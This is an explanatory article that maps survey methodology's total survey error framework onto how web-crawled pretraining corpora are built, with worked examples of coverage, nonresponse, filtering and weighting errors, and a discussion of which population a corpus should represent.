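# Total survey error and web-crawled training data: coverage, selection and processing errors in what language models learn from

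## What is total survey error, and how is a web corpus made?

Total survey error is the difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the population. Survey methodologists divide it by source, such as an outdated list of people, refusals to answer, or a bad question. They developed the idea for censuses, for labour statistics, and for opinion polls, where a few thousand answers stand in for millions of people.

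Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained on a pretraining corpus, a large body of text from which they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Much of that text comes from web crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and saves copies. The crawl misses some pages, some sites block it, and later software discards most of what it collected. These losses resemble the errors that survey statisticians named long ago, though nobody designed the process as a survey.

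### The steps of a survey

Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *The total survey error framework*, uses the example of attitudes to online privacy among adults living in France. Suppose a research institute wants to know what share of these adults are content to let websites keep their personal data. That share is the estimand, the exact quantity the institute is trying to estimate for a stated population. The adults living in France are the target population, the units about which the institute wants to draw a conclusion.

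The institute has no list of every adult, so it uses the country's telephone numbers as its sampling frame, which is the list or equivalent procedure used to draw a sample. Adults without a telephone are missing from the list, shops and offices are on it, and someone with two numbers appears twice. This mismatch between the frame and the target population is called coverage error. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), following the survey methodologist Robert Groves, point out in *TED-On* that this error exists before anyone draws a sample. The institute would therefore still have it after telephoning every number on the list.

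An online course chapter, *Total Survey Error framework*, gives an example of coverage error small enough to check by hand. A firm wants the mean earnings of its ten employees, but its staff list includes two people who have left and omits two who have joined. The mean is 1,515 for the list and 1,475 for the actual staff, so the list's mean is 40 too high before any sampling starts.

Coverage error biases a result only if the people on the frame differ from the people missing from it in whatever one is measuring. They differed in 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled voters from telephone books and vehicle registration lists. By Runestone Academy's figures, 54 percent of its 2.4 million respondents favoured Alf Landon for president. Landon got 36.5 percent of the vote. The *Representation* section of *Bit by Bit* attributes the error partly to wealth, since telephones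 and cars were still fairly new and their owners leaned towards Landon.

Next the institute draws its sample, say 1,000 numbers at random. Each number has an inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. Sampling error is the gap between the sample and the frame that arises because the institute deliberately leaves out most of the frame to save money. Part of this error is due to chance. Eight people from the firm's list of ten can make up 45 different samples, each with its own mean, and the sampling variance is the spread of those 45 means. The rest is sampling bias, which appears when the procedure gives some units too small a chance of selection, or none. If Paul, the best-paid person on the list, can't be selected, the sample means will centre on 1,439 instead of 1,515.

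Statisticians can correct for people's unequal chances of being sampled if they know those chances and none is zero. They weight each person by the inverse of the inclusion probability, so someone who had a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500 people. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history in Statistics Canada's journal, traces this estimator to work by Narain in 1951 and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

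Some people in the sample do not pick up, or they hang up. Nonresponse is the failure to obtain data from a selected unit, and it produces an error when those who answer differ from the rest of the sample. The French survey is a difficult case because people who dislike handing over personal data have a good reason to refuse an interview about it. Other people answer most questions but skip a few, which does more damage if they skip age or income, because the institute needs those to adjust the results at the end.

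Statisticians try to correct these errors by weighting the sample after it is collected. In poststratification, they weight it so that its groups match known population totals. If young adults appear among the respondents half as often as they should, each one counts double. Adjustment error is any error that the weighting leaves or adds. For example, one sample of eight from the firm's list has five women and three men, with a mean of 1,506. Weighting the sexes to half each, as in the real staff, moves the estimate to 1,512, further from the true 1,475. The weighted sample has the right proportions of men and women but still excludes the two new employees, who are not on the list.

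All of this concerns who gets into the estimate. A separate series of steps leads from what the institute wanted to know to what it records. It starts with a concept, here how content people are with websites keeping their data. The institute turns the concept into a question, a respondent answers it, and a clerk or a program turns the answer into an edited record. Measurement error is the difference between the value recorded for a unit and the concept's true value for that unit.

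Error can enter through the question. Someone who clicks "accept all" on every cookie notice may be resigned rather than content, so asking whether people accept cookies would not measure whether they are content with them, even if everyone answered honestly. Methodologists discuss this problem under the names validity and specification error. Error can also enter through the answer, when respondents misremember or give the reply they think is respectable. Processing error arises after collection, as when a coder files a free-text answer under the wrong heading or a cleaning rule deletes valid records. Errors in the sample and in the question have to be addressed separately, because fixing one does not correct the other.

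### Bias, variance and the people who are missing

Imagine that the institute could run the same survey 1,000 times, with a fresh sample each time. *Bit by Bit* uses this thought experiment to separate two kinds of error. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines them:

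mean squared error = bias² + variance

To derive this, we write each estimate's difference from the truth as its difference from the average estimate plus the average estimate's difference from the truth. We then square the sum and average over the repetitions. The cross term drops out because the estimates' differences from their average sum to zero.

Suppose a survey estimates a share near 50 percent using a procedure with a bias of 4 percentage points. With a simple random sample of 1,000, the standard deviation from sampling is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, and the root mean squared error is √(4² + 1.6²), or about 4.3 points. With 100,000 respondents, the sampling part falls to 0.16 points and the total to 4.0, so interviewing a hundred times as many people reduces the total error by only 0.3 points. The usual 95 percent margin of error counts only sampling variance, so it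 shrinks from about 3 points to 0.3 even though the total error barely changes.

Reducing bias can increase total error if it adds enough variance. A procedure with a bias of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point has a root mean squared error of about 1.4 points, compared with 3 points for an unbiased procedure with a standard deviation of 3 points.

In *Roots and Evolution* (2019), Lars Lyberg, who spent more than four decades at Statistics Sweden, breaks the formula for mean squared error down by source. He adds up the biases from specification, frame, measurement, nonresponse, processing and modelling, squares the sum, and then adds the variances and covariances. Because the biases are summed before they are squared, two biases of +4 points contribute 64 to the mean squared error, while +4 and −4 contribute nothing. A statistician who corrects only one of two such opposite biases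 therefore makes the survey worse. Lyberg also rates the risks for a typical survey. Sampling error, which is the one pollsters report, carries a high risk of variance and a low risk of bias. Every other source carries a high risk of bias. Their risk of variance is low for specification and frame errors, medium for nonresponse, and high for measurement, processing and modelling.

When units are missing altogether, whether because the frame lacked them or because they refused, one can write the bias down exactly. The truth is an average over the observed and the missing, each counted in proportion to its share. Subtract that from the mean of the observed, and what remains is:

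bias = missing share × (mean of those observed − mean of those missing)

Suppose a survey misses 40 percent of French adults. Of those who answered, 70 percent are content to let websites keep their data, compared with 30 percent of those who are missing. The survey's estimate is 70 percent, but the true figure is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent. The formula gives the difference directly as 0.4 × (70 − 30) = 16 points.

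This formula includes the response rate but not the number of people interviewed. The response rate alone does not determine the bias. If the missing held the same opinions as everybody else, the bias would be zero at any response rate, and with the same 40-point gap but only 5 percent missing, it would be 2 points. But nobody knows the mean of the missing. Without further assumptions, the data in this example show only that the true figure is between 42 percent (if none of the missing are content) and 82 percent (if all of them are).

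### A tool for planning

Lyberg and Stukel, in *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept*, find the oldest known reference to learning about a whole from a part in the Indian epic Mahabharata. Modern sampling theory starts with a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Until then, statisticians had tried to make the sample a miniature of the population, by choosing balanced cases or by giving every unit the same chance of selection. Neyman showed that random selection with known probabilities, equal or not, yields confidence intervals that hold in large samples whatever the population looks like. Groves (2011), in *Three Eras of Survey Research*, repeats the story that young statisticians in Washington met after work in the Secretary of Agriculture's office to teach each other what the paper implied.

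Lyberg notes that the theory required all the other errors to be very small. This was tolerable for a while, because response rates were often above 90 percent. Groves reports that when somebody first proposed calculating these rates, colleagues objected, "What would you do with the number after you have it?"

In 1944 the statistician W. Edwards Deming published a list of 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey, partly to show how futile it was to work on only one or two. The list included nonresponse, interviewers, processing mistakes and wrong weighting. It left out coverage, and the phrase "total survey error" came later. By 1951 a US Census Bureau paper, *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, described the problem as measuring sampling and nonsampling errors together. Some of this work changed how surveys were run. Prasanta Mahalanobis had shown in India how to assign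 random parts of a sample to different interviewers, so that differences between the parts revealed the interviewers' influence. The Census Bureau later introduced mailed forms for the 1960 census, which removed that influence.

The purpose throughout was to find the survey design with the smallest total error for a given budget. Suppose the institute can pay for either 10,000 quick interviews with a bias of 4 points, or 1,000 interviews where repeated calls to people who did not answer cut the bias to 2 points. The root mean squared errors are about 4.0 and 2.5 points, so the smaller survey is clearly better.

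In practice, those biases are usually unknown. Groves and Lyberg (2010) concede in *Total survey error* that most surveys don't do the extra work needed to measure each component, and they see the framework's lasting value at the design stage. Nine years later, Lyberg still found no producer of statistics who measured the components routinely. So even for surveys, researchers use the framework more often as a checklist than to calculate error. Researchers have since adapted the checklist to data that nobody designed, as Sen and colleagues do for the traces people leave on online platforms and *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) does for training sets.

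### From web pages to training text

Most openly documented web corpora start from the free archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of this archive. Common Crawl still releases a new crawl nearly every month and reports that the October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages.

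The work begins with link discovery, because a crawler can only visit addresses it has. Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. It adds to the database through smaller exploratory crawls and sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. For each new crawl, it picks addresses from the database, favouring sites that are easy to reach through links from other sites.

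The crawler then requests each page, skips anything the site's robots.txt file disallows, and stores the HTML, mostly without images. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August. A host is one named web server, such as en.wikipedia.org. Common Crawl had never visited about a third of the addresses (0.7 billion) before.

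HTML is full of menus, advertisements and code, so corpus builders run text extraction, software that tries to keep only the main text of a page. The next step is language identification, in which a classifier guesses the language of each document and the builders set the minimum confidence for accepting the guess. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept documents classified as English with a confidence above 0.5. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a pipeline for Portuguese with a second classifier behind the first and a threshold of 0.87. For Pashto, *PashtoCorp* (2026) uses a simpler test, requiring at least 70 percent of a document's tokens to be in Pashto script.

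Deduplication removes copies. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and compares the fingerprints. To find near copies, it compares overlapping runs of words. This still misses pages built from a common template, such as salary calculators for different American states, so Li and colleagues also compare documents by meaning. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, and similar documents get similar lists.

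A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps or discards documents by their predicted usefulness for training. The rules are crude, such as discarding documents with too few words or too many symbols. The classifiers learn to imitate someone else's judgement. For CuraWeb, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o labelled 500,000 documents for qualities such as coherence and educational value, and a much smaller model learned to predict the labels for billions more.

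CuraWeb is an English corpus that Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, made from Common Crawl's releases of 2013 to 2024. They counted the documents left after each step, in their own order, with quality filters ahead of the search for near copies:

| After this step | Documents left (billions) | Share of the raw total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 | 100% |
| Removal of exact copies | 41.4 | 22.4% |
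| Removal of blocklisted addresses | 39.1 | 21.1% |
| Rule-based quality filter | 34.2 | 18.5% |
| Model-based quality filter | 23.2 | 12.5% |
| Removal of near copies | 7.97 | 4.3% |
| Removal of copies in meaning | 6.42 | 3.5% |

The survival rate of 3.5 percent is low partly because more than three quarters of the raw documents were exact copies of others, as one would expect from twelve years of crawls that keep returning to the same sites. About 16 percent of the 41.4 billion distinct documents survive. The builders' choices also affect these numbers a great deal. Li and colleagues had loosened the usual rules, which they thought too harsh on mathematics and technical writing. With the old thresholds, the rule-based step would have left 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion.

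Builders then combine the remaining text using mixture weights, the shares of training tokens that each source, language or topic receives. Many also add smaller collections such as Wikipedia to the web text. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), on South African languages, keeps the languages in the proportions found in its sources to avoid wasting scarce text. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues sampled documents with a probability that rises with a score weighted 60 percent on quality and 40 percent on diversity, yielding 2 trillion tokens.

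Only now does training start. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Over the whole corpus the procedure tries to make this quantity small:

loss = average over all tokens of −log(probability assigned to the token that came next)

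The average is over tokens, so a long document counts more than a short one, and a page with three copies left after deduplication counts three times.

Few builders do all of this themselves. Most of those in Baack's review used a filtered version of Common Crawl that someone else had published, often C4, from Google, or Pile-CC, the web portion of a collection by the research group EleutherAI. CCNet, an early pipeline, scored pages by how predictable their text was to a small language model. Builders now compare their English corpora with others such as RefinedWeb, FineWeb, DCLM, Nemotron-CC, Dolma 3 and FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb that favours educational pages. Corpora for other languages include mC4 (101 languages), CC-100, OSCAR, CulturaX, MADLAD-400, GlotCC and FineWeb2.

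These corpora differ widely, even when they start from the same archive. For Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, *PashtoCorp* lists about 4,000 documents in MADLAD-400, 37,000 in GlotCC, 257,000 in CC-100 and 484,000 in FineWeb2. Filtering cannot account for all of this difference, because the corpora also draw on different sets of crawls.

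## Which survey error matches which step in building a corpus?

Survey methodologists call web pages found data. In *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data*, Biemer and Amaya define found data as data that were not collected primarily for statistics but may still contain useful information about a population. Researchers have adapted total survey error to such data and, more recently, to machine learning. Together, their frameworks include most of what is needed to describe a web corpus, though no single framework includes all of it.

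### Errors in data that nobody designed

Paul Biemer, a statistician at the research institute RTI International, started from the finished file and ignored how it came about. His 2014 talk *Total Survey Error: Adapting the Paradigm for Big Data* treats a dataset as a table with a row for each unit in the population and a column for each variable:

total error = row error + column error + cell error

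A row in a dataset can be missing, describe something outside the population, or repeat another row. A column can hold something other than what the researcher needs, which is specification error. A cell can be wrong or empty. These six types of error apply to a census as well as to a log of web searches.

A year later, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) applied the scheme to a file of one week's Google searches (Japec, Kreuter and colleagues, 2015, *AAPOR Report on Big Data*). People without internet access have no row in the file, heavy searchers have many, and some rows come from computer programs. The report illustrates column error with a hypothetical business register in which "number of employees" should count only people who received a pay cheque last month but also includes staff on unpaid leave.

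The table shows that something is wrong but not why, so Japec and colleagues added a list of processing steps, each with its own errors. A person or machine generates the data, an analyst extracts and transforms them, and then filters and analyses them. Their best example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches and was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. One explanation is an error that nobody could have found by inspecting the rows and columns: Google had started to recommend flu searches to people who typed "fever" or "cough", and then counted those searches as signs of flu. The task force compares this to an interviewer who tells coughing respondents that they might have flu and then asks whether they have it.

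Biemer pointed out that big datasets are often not rectangular, which is a serious problem for text. We can treat each document as a row, but it has no columns until somebody decides what its words should measure.

In *Total error in a big data world*, Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020) wanted a single framework for comparing a survey with found data, error by error. They tried it on the floor area of American homes, using a 2015 government survey of energy use and three commercial databases, including that of the property website Zillow. Biemer and Amaya give some of the figures in *Assessing and Improving the Accuracy of Estimators from Blended Data*. In the survey, 58.2 percent of households did not respond, and 19.2 percent left out the floor area. Zillow lacked the floor area for only 22 percent of homes, but it omitted another 15.3 percent from its listings, while the survey's frame missed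 almost none.

They then rated each source from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on seven kinds of error. The survey averaged 2.3, while Zillow and the merged dataset each averaged 1.7. The average is crude because it gives duplicate homes the same weight as missing ones, regardless of the quantity being estimated, but comparing the ratings shows where each source is weak.

Sen and colleagues went further for online platforms with TED-On, a scheme that separates errors that come from the platform, from the traces people leave there (posts, likes, searches) and from the users who leave them. A platform reaches only some people, and its design changes what they do. For example, Twitter's character limit forces them to be terse. Suppose a researcher wants to know what people think of the American president and collects searches containing "Trump". The results include searches about playing a trump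 card and miss searches for "the president", so they don't accurately measure opinions of the president. If teenagers tend to use other words for the president, the keyword also excludes many of them, and the data under-represent teenagers.

This matters for corpora because a quality filter that removes documents also removes their authors. Sen and colleagues also note that a researcher can delete irrelevant traces later, but can recover missed ones only by collecting again. Likewise, a corpus builder can rerun a filter on Common Crawl's stored pages, but can't recover a page that vanished in 2015 before any crawler fetched it.

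### Extensions to machine learning

In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Marco Puts, David Salgado and Piet Daas borrow an example from the statistician Deming. A factory's machine makes bolts, and workers pack them in boxes of 100. The owner may want to know how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Official statistics mostly deal with the first kind of question, while machine learning deals with the second because a model has to predict cases nobody has seen yet.

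The Total Machine Learning Error scheme therefore has two populations. The training population is the process that generated the training data, and the target population is where someone will use the model. If the two differ, the model can fail even when the sample represents the training population perfectly. The usual test won't reveal this because developers test on a set-aside part of their own data, so whatever is missing from the training data is missing from the test too.

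Lam, Puts and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Measurement and Representational Errors in Smart Survey Datasets*, apply the scheme to a model that sorts products on shopping receipts for a Dutch household budget survey. The training products came from four supermarkets, but households buy from every shop in the country. In their illustration, someone has labelled apples as bread, so the model makes the same mistake. The model also classifies a hammer as fish. Better labelling would fix the first error but not the second. They leave measuring the size of these errors to future work.

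*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) also draws on total survey error. It disputes a common view that a flexible enough neural network makes errors from the choice of model negligible. That view assumes all the relevant variables are available and free of measurement error.

All of this concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with a correct answer. Puts and colleagues accept as "fundamentally accurate" an objection that survey errors are hard to translate even to this setting. Translating them to pretraining is harder still, because the correct answer is whichever token came next in the cleaned text, and there is no annotator to make a mistake.

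Survey methodologists have studied human labelling most, where people mark a post as offensive or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labellers behave much like survey respondents and take similar shortcuts. They describe an experiment in which labellers judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with both questions on one screen or on separate screens. Labellers applied both labels more often when the questions were on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better.

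In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) match survey errors to data collection problems in a table for an AAPOR course. Coverage error becomes missing annotators, sampling becomes the choice of which annotators to employ, and interviewer effects become annotator effects. They list web scraping as a source of training data but leave it aside to focus on human labels. They also warn that "representative" has two meanings. A survey should contain groups in their true proportions, whereas someone training a classifier may want equal numbers of each class and will oversample the rare one, which is good practice in machine learning but a distortion by the survey standard.

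Other researchers have applied the idea to finished models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes Total Evaluation Error, which divides the variance of a test score among sources such as test items, prompt wording and the models acting as judges. On a safety benchmark with 141 items and three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording accounted for less than half a percent. Adding judges therefore helps more than adding items. The scheme covers only reliability, so three judges that make the same mistake would still appear reliable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes TS2E, a further adaptation for studies in which language models act as survey respondents.

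Nobody seems to have published a full mapping of total survey error onto pretraining corpora. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) comes close in a passage that attributes "coverage bias" to internet training data and compares it to the problem of sampling frames. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, urges builders to document what their filters removed as well as what they kept, but doesn't use the survey categories. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines 35 types of error for tables and leaves text to future work.

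### A mapping for web corpora

The table below is a synthesis of these schemes, not an established standard. "Close" means the survey definition also applies to the corpus and the error can be measured in much the same way. "Loose" means a similar loss or distortion occurs but does not meet some condition of the survey definition. "Absent" means corpus builders usually take no corresponding step.

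| Survey step | Corpus step | Error | Example | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the target population | Usually none | None of its own, but the other errors depend on it | "English text" could stand for speakers, writers or pages | Absent |
| Compile a frame | Discover addresses | Coverage error | No known site links to a page | Loose |
| Draw a sample | Choose addresses to fetch | Selection error | Well-linked sites crowd out obscure ones | Loose |
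| Get answers from the sample | Request the pages | Nonresponse | A robots.txt file bars the crawler | Close |
| Turn a concept into a question | None | Specification error | Nobody asked the author anything | Absent |
| Record each answer | Copy what the author wrote | Measurement error | A paid review praises a product its author dislikes | Loose |
| Code and edit answers | Extract text, identify its language | Processing error | A classifier labels an English paragraph Icelandic | Close |
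| Remove repeated entries | Deduplicate | Duplication or processing error | Fifty sites carry one news agency story | Loose |
| Remove ineligible entries | Apply quality filters | Processing error | A minimum length deletes short poems | Loose |
| Weight groups to known totals | Set mixture weights | Adjustment error | A builder doubles the share of mathematics | Loose |
| Compute the estimate | Train the model | Modelling error | A small model barely learns a rare language | Loose |

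Nonresponse closely matches failed requests in a crawl, because the crawler starts with a definite list of addresses. One can count the failures and apply the formula from the previous section (missing share times the difference between observed and missing) to that list. Unlike in a survey, however, a site's owner can turn the crawler away on behalf of thousands of people who wrote there.

Text extraction and language identification are also close matches because someone can go back and check the results. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), annotators read 200 supposedly Icelandic paragraphs from each of four web corpora. In mC4, 24 of the 200 were in the wrong language, compared with two in each of the other corpora. A survey office checks its coders in the same way, by having someone else recode a sample of the answers.

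Coverage and selection errors are hard to assess in a web crawl because there is no separate list of the web to compare with the crawler's list, and the crawler does not give each page a known chance of selection. Deduplication is similar but not identical in the two fields. In a telephone survey, someone with two numbers is still one person, so statisticians correct for the extra chance of selection. If fifty sites carry the same story, fifty editors decided to publish the same text, so whether 49 of the copies are errors depends on what the corpus is for.

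Quality filters and mixture weights serve a different purpose from their survey counterparts. An institute surveying adults in France deletes a shop's telephone number because the shop is outside that population, whereas a corpus builder deletes a page because a model would probably learn little from it. Similarly, statisticians weight towards census totals, but Li and colleagues weighted CuraWeb towards quality and diversity. The effects of these choices can be described in survey terms, but calling them errors would require a target, which the builders never set.

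### Pages, hosts, authors or tokens

Biemer's scheme depends on everyone agreeing what a row is. In a survey of attitudes, a row is a person, but in a web corpus it could be a page, a host, an author or a token, and the choice can change the results a great deal. For example, if a corpus comes from an online shop with short product descriptions, a forum, and one person's blog of long essays, the shop will probably make up a larger share of the pages than of the tokens.

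| Host | Pages | Authors | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 900 (90%) | 4 (2%) | 90,000 (30%) |
| Forum | 90 (9%) | 195 (97.5%) | 90,000 (30%) |
| Blog | 10 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 120,000 (40%) |

Suppose that only the forum uses British spelling. British spelling then accounts for 33 percent of hosts, 9 percent of pages, 97.5 percent of authors or 30 percent of tokens, depending on the unit counted. All four figures are correct, and crawling and filtering introduced no errors.

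Training uses the token as its unit, because the loss is an average over tokens. The blogger therefore counts for as much as 260 average forum members. A survey institute would regard that as a gross inequality between respondents and correct it by giving each person's entries less weight the more of them there were. But this requires knowing who wrote what. Sen and colleagues point out that even on platforms, researchers can't always link a trace to an account, and much of the web has no accounts.

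Reports of what a filter removed have the same ambiguity. A rule that drops pages with fewer than 200 tokens would delete the shop, which accounts for 90 percent of the pages, 30 percent of the tokens and 2 percent of the authors. CuraWeb's 3.5 percent survival rate is a share of documents. The share of authors who remain in the corpus could be far higher or lower, and nobody has counted them.

Even a word count depends on the unit. A word can be frequent in a corpus because a few pages repeat it many times. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, calls these spikes frequency bursts and found that they affect which words seem to belong to a corpus's core vocabulary.

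### Why the errors do not simply add

The plus signs in Biemer's formula are only a way of listing the errors, and Japec and colleagues call the formula heuristic. Messing's variances can be summed only because the underlying model assumes independent random effects. That assumption is hard to believe for a corpus, where each step works on whatever the previous steps left.

A formula for censuses makes this dependence explicit. In *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026), the error for one person is:

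error = (1 − captured) + captured × misplaced

Each term on the right is 1 if it is true of the person and 0 if not. The census can put someone at the wrong address only if it has captured that person, just as text extraction can garble only pages that the crawler fetched. If the crawler misses 40 percent of pages and extraction garbles 10 percent of the rest, the two steps together lose or damage 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 percent of pages, rather than 50 percent.

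Losses can also move from one type of error to another. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* treats undercoverage and nonresponse as distinct errors that are often connected in practice. If a crawler doesn't have the addresses of a newspaper's pages, those pages count as undercoverage. If it then discovers the addresses but the newspaper refuses it access, coverage improves and nonresponse gets worse, while the text in the corpus stays the same.

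Biases in the make-up of a corpus combine in yet another way. Suppose that half of all pages are informal (forum posts, say) and half are formal, and that the crawler prefers formal pages, so that only 40 percent of what it fetches is informal. A quality filter then keeps 30 percent of the informal pages and 60 percent of the formal ones. What changes by a fixed factor is the odds, the number of informal pages for each formal one:

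odds after filtering = odds before × (share of informal pages kept / share of formal pages kept)

In this example, the ratio of informal to other pages in the corpus is (40/60) × (30/60) = 1/3, so informal pages make up 25 percent of the corpus. The crawler alone would have lowered their share by 10 percentage points and the filter alone by 16.7. Together they lower it by 25 points, slightly less than the 26.7-point sum of their separate effects.

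The factor for the filter can change from one crawl to the next. If the builder keeps the best-scoring tenth of each crawl, a page needs a higher score to be kept when the crawl contains more high-scoring pages. The filter's effect measured on one crawl therefore may not hold for another.

A filter can also undo an earlier bias. If it kept 60 percent of the informal pages and 40 percent of the formal ones, the corpus would end up half informal, like the web in this example, even though both the crawler and the filter are biased. If an engineer then removed the crawler's preference for formal pages, the same filter would turn an even split into a corpus that is 60 percent informal.

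## What population is a training corpus meant to represent?

In the last example, the filter undid the crawler's bias because the target population was the web, which was half informal. Compared with everything people write in a day, including text messages, the same corpus would probably be far too formal. Nothing in the corpus shows which comparison is right.

Survey errors all depend on this choice. Suppose the French institute decides to describe telephone owners instead of adults. Adults without telephones then stop being a coverage error, although every number in the institute's file stays the same. Measurement error likewise requires something the institute wanted to know, and poststratification requires population totals to weight towards. Sampling error compares the sample with the frame, but the frame matters only because it stands in for the target population. For the share of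 some kind of text in a corpus, the definition is:

error = share in the corpus − share in the target population

Anyone who has the corpus can count the first share, but the second requires a target population, which builders of general-purpose models usually don't define. Builders of specialised models come closer. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a corpus entirely in Brazilian Portuguese, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes gathering Japanese text as broadly as possible to build a national model for Japan. Both still state a purpose without defining a population. Manacá-1B's corpus, for example, combines web pages, legal documents and Wikipedia, and choosing Brazilian Portuguese doesn't determine how much of the corpus should be legal text.

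### Five possible targets

The most obvious candidate is the web, with the page as the unit. Common Crawl's director writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset "should be representative of the open web" (Skrenta, 2026). But nobody knows how many pages there are. Behrendt (2022) asked Common Crawl's mailing list, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* The computer scientist Henry Thompson replied that the question has no answer, because servers create many pages on the fly for a particular visitor and moment. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by taking Common Crawl's captures as their population. They count 194.9 billion captures in 71 crawls, 112.7 billion of them with at least 500 characters of main text, but these totals can't show what Common Crawl missed.

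A broader target is all human writing, including letters, private messages and books that nobody has scanned. The unit could be a text or a word, and nobody knows the total of either. People appeal loosely to this target when they say that a model learned from human language, but no prominent corpus builder seems to defend it. The web is also becoming less representative of human writing as AI text spreads. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, including 32.8 percent of pages only in English and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. Removing the AI pages would lower the English-only share of pages with a known language from about 37 to 32 percent.

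A third possibility is to represent speakers, counting each person as one unit. Censuses and surveys give rough totals, although they differ in how they separate one language from another and in how well someone must speak a language to count. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* argues for this target, pointing out that some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little text online, so models work worst where information is already hard to get. This target gives equal weight to people who never write anything, which no crawl can do directly.

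Someone who wants a model to answer questions correctly might prefer the facts of the world as the target. Facts have no agreed unit, total or natural frequency. Canberra is the capital of Australia however many pages mention it. Mentions can be very uneven. Of the about 4.3 million people, places and other things that texts in the *LMEnt* (2025) corpus link to, 74 percent have ten links or fewer, while 13,000 have more than a thousand. This unevenness is an error only if every entity deserves similar attention. Developers who grade models on factual questions implicitly adopt a target of this kind. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines this choice by checking which countries supply the sources behind one such test, SimpleQA.

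The last candidate population is the requests that users will make. A company can count the requests it has received, but not future ones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens. Whether this helps users depends on how closely the benchmark questions resemble their requests.

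What people ask language models also changes over time. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has overtaken writing as the largest category. Requests also depend on the model. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), a study of 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024, found that people used English more than expected in places where models handled the local languages badly. A corpus that copied those requests might contain more English than these people want, and training models on it would give them another reason to keep using English.

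### How much English is too much?

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports that software identified 41.1 percent of pages in the March 2026 crawl as English. The size of the bias depends on which population one compares this share with.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives the share of the world's population that speaks English. *Whose Facts Count?* cites an estimate for internet users from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates the language of web pages and counts each language version of a multilingual site, while W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts whole sites.

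Figures for prompts come from three collections. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot platforms. *Whose Facts Count?* checked 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older collection from public chat sites. *compar:IA* (2026) covers a French government site where visitors compare chatbots.

| Possible target | English share | Error of the crawl (percentage points) |
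|---|---|---|
| People in the world | 18.5% | +22.6 |
| Internet users | 25.9% | +15.2 |
| Web pages | 20.1% | +21.0 |
| Websites | 49.5% | −8.4 |
| Publicly shared conversations | 61.8% | −20.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | 76.3% | −35.2 |
| Prompts on the French site | 8.6% | +32.5 |

The crawl has too much English to represent the world's speakers and too little to represent the people who shared their conversations, by roughly the same amount. Common Crawl's aim of representing the open web doesn't settle whether English is overrepresented or underrepresented, because OBDILCI estimates that English makes up 20 percent of pages, while W3Techs finds it on nearly half of sites. Weighting sites by popularity would raise the English share further, since W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) finds English on 59.8 percent of the top 1,000 sites.

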